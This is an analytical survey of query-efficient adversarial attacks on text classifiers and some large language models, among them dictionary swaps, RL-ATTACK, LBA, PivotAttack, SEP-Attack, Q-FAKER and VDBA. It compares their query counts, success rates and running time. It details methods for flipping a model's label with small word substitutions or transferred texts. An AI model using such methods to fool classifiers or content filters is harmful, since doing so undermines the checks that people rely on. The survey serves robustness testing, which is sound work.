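The published attack makes its swaps one after another, but like PWWS, it could probably run in very few rounds. The tester knows the correct label and therefore which dictionary to use, and the dictionary fixes the order of the swaps.

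### How many texts repay the preparation

Preparation pays for itself once the queries saved in the test equal the queries spent beforehand:

number of texts = preparation queries / queries saved per text

The dictionary as built saves 78 queries per text compared with TextFooler and 758 compared with BERT-Attack. The number of queries needed to build it is less certain, because Enhos and colleagues describe the work inconsistently. They mention 250,000 scored pairs of a word and a substitute, 100,000 attacks in total, and 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of the 200 words, which would make two million attacks. The table assumes one query per pair, or 107 queries per attack.

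| Preparation | Queries | Texts needed, compared with TextFooler | Texts needed, compared with BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 pairs | 250,000 | 3,200 | 330 |
| 100,000 attacks | 10.7 million | 138,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 million attacks | 213 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |

Even with the lowest estimate, a test of 1,000 texts would not save enough queries over TextFooler to make up for the preparation. But if TextFooler really needs 1,134 queries per review, the number of texts needed to make up for it falls from 3,200 to about 230.

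The result is better in wall-clock time. Enhos and colleagues put the preparation time for the 250,000 pairs at under an hour on one A100. If the attacks ran on similar hardware, the time saved makes up for an hour of preparation after about 270 texts compared with TextFooler and 50 compared with BERT-Attack. Because the pairs don't depend on each other, the program can score them in large batches at about 14 milliseconds each, whereas TextFooler took 207 milliseconds per query. Batching would save less time on a large model that one long query already keeps busy, and making up for the preparation would then take closer to 3,200 texts.

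A tester can also build a dictionary once and reuse it on several victims. A dictionary built on BERT succeeded on 96.8% of texts against a convolutional network, with an average of 35 queries, and on 96.4% against a recurrent network, with an average of 34. The best swaps differ between models, but updating the scores over 2,000 attacks on the new victim lowered both averages to about 29 queries. The experiment didn't include a large language model, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary built on BERT, which takes less compute to run, would also work on one.

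### Training an attacker with RL-ATTACK

A dictionary scores a swap without using the rest of the sentence. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose replacements that suit the context. Their attacker is a copy of BERT that assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. Training adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters.

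The attacker learns which replacements to make through reinforcement learning. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions, and the program sends the altered text to the victim. The reward is the fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label, and the program makes replacements with high rewards more likely. Training requires the victim's scores but not its weights.

In the test, the attack ranks the tokens by the effect of deleting each one, takes the top three, and tries up to 40 proposals for each. If the tester batches the queries, one pass takes at most four rounds, one for the ranking and one for each position. Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for language inference, changing only the second sentence of each pair. MNLI has a "matched" test set with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one with other kinds. The table gives the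 accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0%, 13 | 0.9%, 15 | 0.8%, 16 |
| Same attacker without training | 5.7%, 18 | 3.0%, 14 | 2.1%, 32 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.7%, 16 | 7.9%, 19 | 7.0%, 24 |
| TextFooler | 4.0%, 60 | 9.6%, 78 | 8.3%, 86 |

The abstract's figure of 2% accuracy "within 20 queries" appears to refer to these averages, since a single attack could try 120 proposals.

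Training made the attack succeed more often on all three test sets, but it explains only part of the low query count. The untrained attacker already needed far fewer queries than TextFooler. It edits short sentences and may use any token, while TextFooler must find synonyms. In one example, RL-ATTACK replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", which produced "peopleg". The reward in these experiments didn't account for meaning, and the attack has no rule about grammar. A sentence encoder still scored RL-ATTACK's SNLI texts as closer to the originals than TextFooler's (0.65 compared with 0.45), probably because RL-ATTACK changed 5.1% of the text instead of 18.5%. The paper includes no human ratings.

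Chen and colleagues don't report the number of training queries. They argue that these queries matter little because the attacker trains against offline models that take few resources to run. In the language inference tests, however, the attacker trained against the same classifiers that it later attacked.

If training uses 16,000 texts, about as many as in another of the paper's experiments, with one query for each original and one for each altered version, it takes 32,000 queries. Compared with TextFooler, the trained attacker saves that many queries after attacking 460 to 680 texts, depending on the test set. Compared with the untrained attacker, it takes 2,000 texts on mismatched MNLI and 6,400 on SNLI. On matched MNLI, the trained attacker never makes up for the training queries, because it used one more query per text than the untrained one. Training once on all of SNLI's roughly 570,000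 training pairs would raise the SNLI figures to about 24,000 texts compared with TextFooler and 228,000 compared with the untrained attacker.

Training also takes many rounds, because each update changes the attacker that generates the next batch. With 16 texts per batch, 16,000 texts take 1,000 rounds, whereas the pairs for a dictionary could all go in one round. Chen and colleagues counted queries but did not measure wall-clock time.

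### Why attacks that see only labels run in sequence

The dictionary attack needs scores while it learns, but the test only requires checking whether the label changes. Ranking words by deletion requires scores during the test too, because most deletions leave the label unchanged.

A label is more informative near the decision boundary, where the victim's answer changes. If a text has already crossed the boundary and "positive" has a score of 0.48, restoring one word can bring the old label back. Many hard-label attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that has the wrong label, then make it more like the original while keeping it just across the boundary.

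HQA-Attack first puts back as many original words as it can, then goes through the positions that are still changed. According to Guo and colleagues, it tests one "transition" synonym at each position to estimate which direction to move in among the word vectors, so it doesn't have to query the model with every synonym. It settles each position before moving on to the next.

The attack has to test positions one after another because the label depends on the whole text. Suppose an altered film review contains substitutes for both "charming" and "witty". Restoring either word alone leaves the label wrong, but restoring both makes it correct again. An attack that tested the two restorations separately in the same round would miss this combined effect. Checking every combination in advance would take far too many queries.

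### LBA and PivotAttack

LBA, Guo and colleagues' method, also moves from one text to the next, but it saves queries by discarding some proposals before they are sent to the victim model. The selection uses counts of successful positions, along with each proposal's similarity to the original, number of changes, grammar and fluency. These checks require running a sentence encoder, a grammar checker and GPT-2 on each proposal. The paper gives no wall-clock times, so it is unknown how much time they add.

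The researchers tested LBA on three large language models, with at most 50 queries per text for MR and 200 for Yelp. These limits include the queries for the random starting text. The next table gives the success rates and the share of words changed.

| Victim and test set | Success rate, both attacks | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MR | 89.6% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
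| LLaMA-2-7B, Yelp | 63.1% | 28.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, MR | 96.6% | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, Yelp | 74.7% | 23.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MR | 71.7% | 31.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Yelp | 50.7% | 31.4% | 22.3% |

The success rates are identical because both attacks find a starting text in the same way and then only improve a text that already works. With few queries, LBA gets closer to the original than HQA-Attack does, but the difference can shrink with a larger budget. Against BERT on MR, LBA changed 14.0% of the words and HQA-Attack 25.2% with 50 queries. With 150 queries, they changed 12.1% and 14.4%.

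Many of these altered texts no longer mean the same thing as the originals. In one successful attack on LLaMA-2-7B, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of the original MR reviews, but to only 66.2% of those that LBA had altered in attacks on BERT with 50 queries. Ten volunteers who read texts made with a larger query budget agreed with the original label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB.

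PivotAttack starts with the original text instead of a heavily altered one. Liang and colleagues allowed it 100 queries per text, up to 80 of them to search for the pivot set, the words that keep the label from changing. For each word in the set, the attack considers 50 substitutes and picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar, so it doesn't need to query them all. Before this search, it masks random words to find and skip texts whose label is unlikely to change. With a limit of 300 queries, leaving out this check lowered the success rate against a recurrent network from 49.8% to 47.9% on MR.

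PivotAttack's success rates look much lower than LBA's, mainly because the experiments used different limits on how many words could be changed. Both papers tested LeapAttack, an older hard-label attack, against BERT on MR with 100 queries. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, LeapAttack succeeded on 93.6% of texts and changed 17.0% of the words. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, it succeeded on 37.6% of texts and changed 5.0% of the words.

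PivotAttack's lead over the other attacks was usually small on language models, as the results for two models without fine-tuning show.

| Victim and test set | PivotAttack | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, MR | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, Yelp | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, MR | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, Yelp | 39.8% | 38.6% |

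On Yahoo questions, which have ten possible topics, PivotAttack succeeded against the same Qwen model on 93.5% of texts. That rate is weak evidence about robustness, because the model classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly before the attack. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy rose to 64.0% and the attack's success rate fell to 46.2%.

The sampling method that picks the pivot words is guaranteed, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, to choose a word set within *ε* of the best available set, measured by how often the label stays the same. Liang and colleagues set *ε* to 0.9 and *δ* to 0.85, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its probability of holding is only guaranteed to be at least 15%. At these settings, the sampling may stop soon after its first estimates. The attack would then be less sequential than its design suggests, because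 a tester could send the queries for every candidate word's first estimate together. The paper reports query counts but no wall-clock times.

### Texts made on other models

If a tester makes all the altered texts in advance, the victim can process them in a single round. *SEP-Attack* does this with an ensemble of four models. To attack BERT, for example, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. It makes candidate texts with several weightings of these models, because nobody knows beforehand which model most resembles the victim.

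It then selects ten texts per original. For each candidate, it makes a few small changes and checks whether the ensemble still tends to give the wrong label, because a text that works only in one exact form is less likely to fool another model. The test counts as a success if any of the ten texts changes the victim's label.

| Victim | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
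| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

*SEP-Attack*'s success rate is 17 to 29 percentage points lower on the large language models than on BERT, perhaps because the large models have less in common with the ensemble. In the TF-Attack experiments, BERT-Attack queried a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B directly and succeeded on 76.6% of AG News texts and 80.5% of Yelp reviews. The models and limits differ, but the comparison suggests that attacking without the victim's feedback lowers the success rate by roughly 38 points on AG News and 15 on Yelp. Two older transfer attacks did much worse than *SEP-Attack* on the three large models, with success rates between 9% and 22%. Altered texts also transferred poorly in the TF-Attack test.

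On BERT, *SEP-Attack* beat attacks that were allowed 100 queries. It succeeded on 99.1% of IMDB texts, compared with 45.4% for Blockwise Bayesian Attack and 7.1% for TextFooler. But 100 queries aren't enough for TextFooler to rank the words of a typical IMDB review, let alone replace them. The comparison is therefore relevant to testers with a strict query limit, but it doesn't show that transfer works better than an ordinary search.

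In the paper, the attack on BERT took 20.6 seconds on AG News and 245.4 seconds on Yelp, apparently per text, on Nvidia A800 GPUs. At that rate, the 500 Yelp reviews in the experiment would take about 34 hours on one GPU. The Yelp time is shorter than the 16 minutes or more per IMDB review that older attacks took on LLaMA in *TF-Attack*, but much longer than the nine seconds or so that an efficient greedy attack would need for a 300-token text on a model with 7 billion parameters, according to the earlier A100 calculation. The tester would have to reuse the texts on about 26 models before transfer saved any time compared with that greedy attack.

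### Attacks that get no feedback from the victim

*SEP-Attack* sends ten texts and needs only one to work. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) makes one text per original and sends it to the victim only in the final test. It keeps the first half of the original and uses GPT-2 to write a new second half. A small classifier on top of GPT-2 learns the victim's task from a different dataset. As GPT-2 writes, the attack adjusts GPT-2's internal values ten times per token to push this classifier towards the wrong label.

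Against BERT classifiers, the attack succeeded on 0.7% and 5.1% of texts in two spam datasets, but on 43.3% and 54.6% in two datasets of sensitive information. Na and colleagues report that older attacks mostly failed on these datasets, but they allowed those attacks only ten queries, too few to rank the words of even a moderately long sentence.

Human readers labelled the new texts correctly almost as often as the originals, at 82% compared with 84% on one of the sensitive-information datasets and 94% compared with 97% on one of the spam datasets. But an attack that rewrites half of a text doesn't test whether a classifier withstands small changes. It also shifts the delay to the tester's own machine, where generating 100 tokens takes about 1,000 sequential adjustments. The main comparison covers success rates and queries, and an appendix discusses time complexity.

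VDBA (Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack) doesn't need labelled data. In *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) start with the unlabelled texts that they want to alter. A pre-trained model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. The program trains a substitute classifier to tell the groups apart, then attacks it. The idea is that moving a text into the other group will often change the victim's label too.

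Two groups only crudely approximate the victim's categories. With emotion labels, for example, happy and surprised texts may fall into one group and angry and fearful texts into the other, with neutral texts near the border. A neutral text can then switch groups without changing its real label. The program therefore divides each group again and trains further classifiers. Three levels give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 substitute classifiers. The program runs several existing attacks against each and keeps the text that combines a large change in the substitute's answer with high similarity to the original.

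Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 45.99% against large language models, including Qwen2 and OpenAI's GPT models, without any queries during the attack. That is the best result from several combinations, so a tester should expect a lower rate on average. Their abstract and introduction compare attacks by success rate and number of queries, not wall-clock time. The SST5 test set grades film reviews on a five-point scale, so a successful attack there may only have changed the model's rating from "positive" to "very positive".
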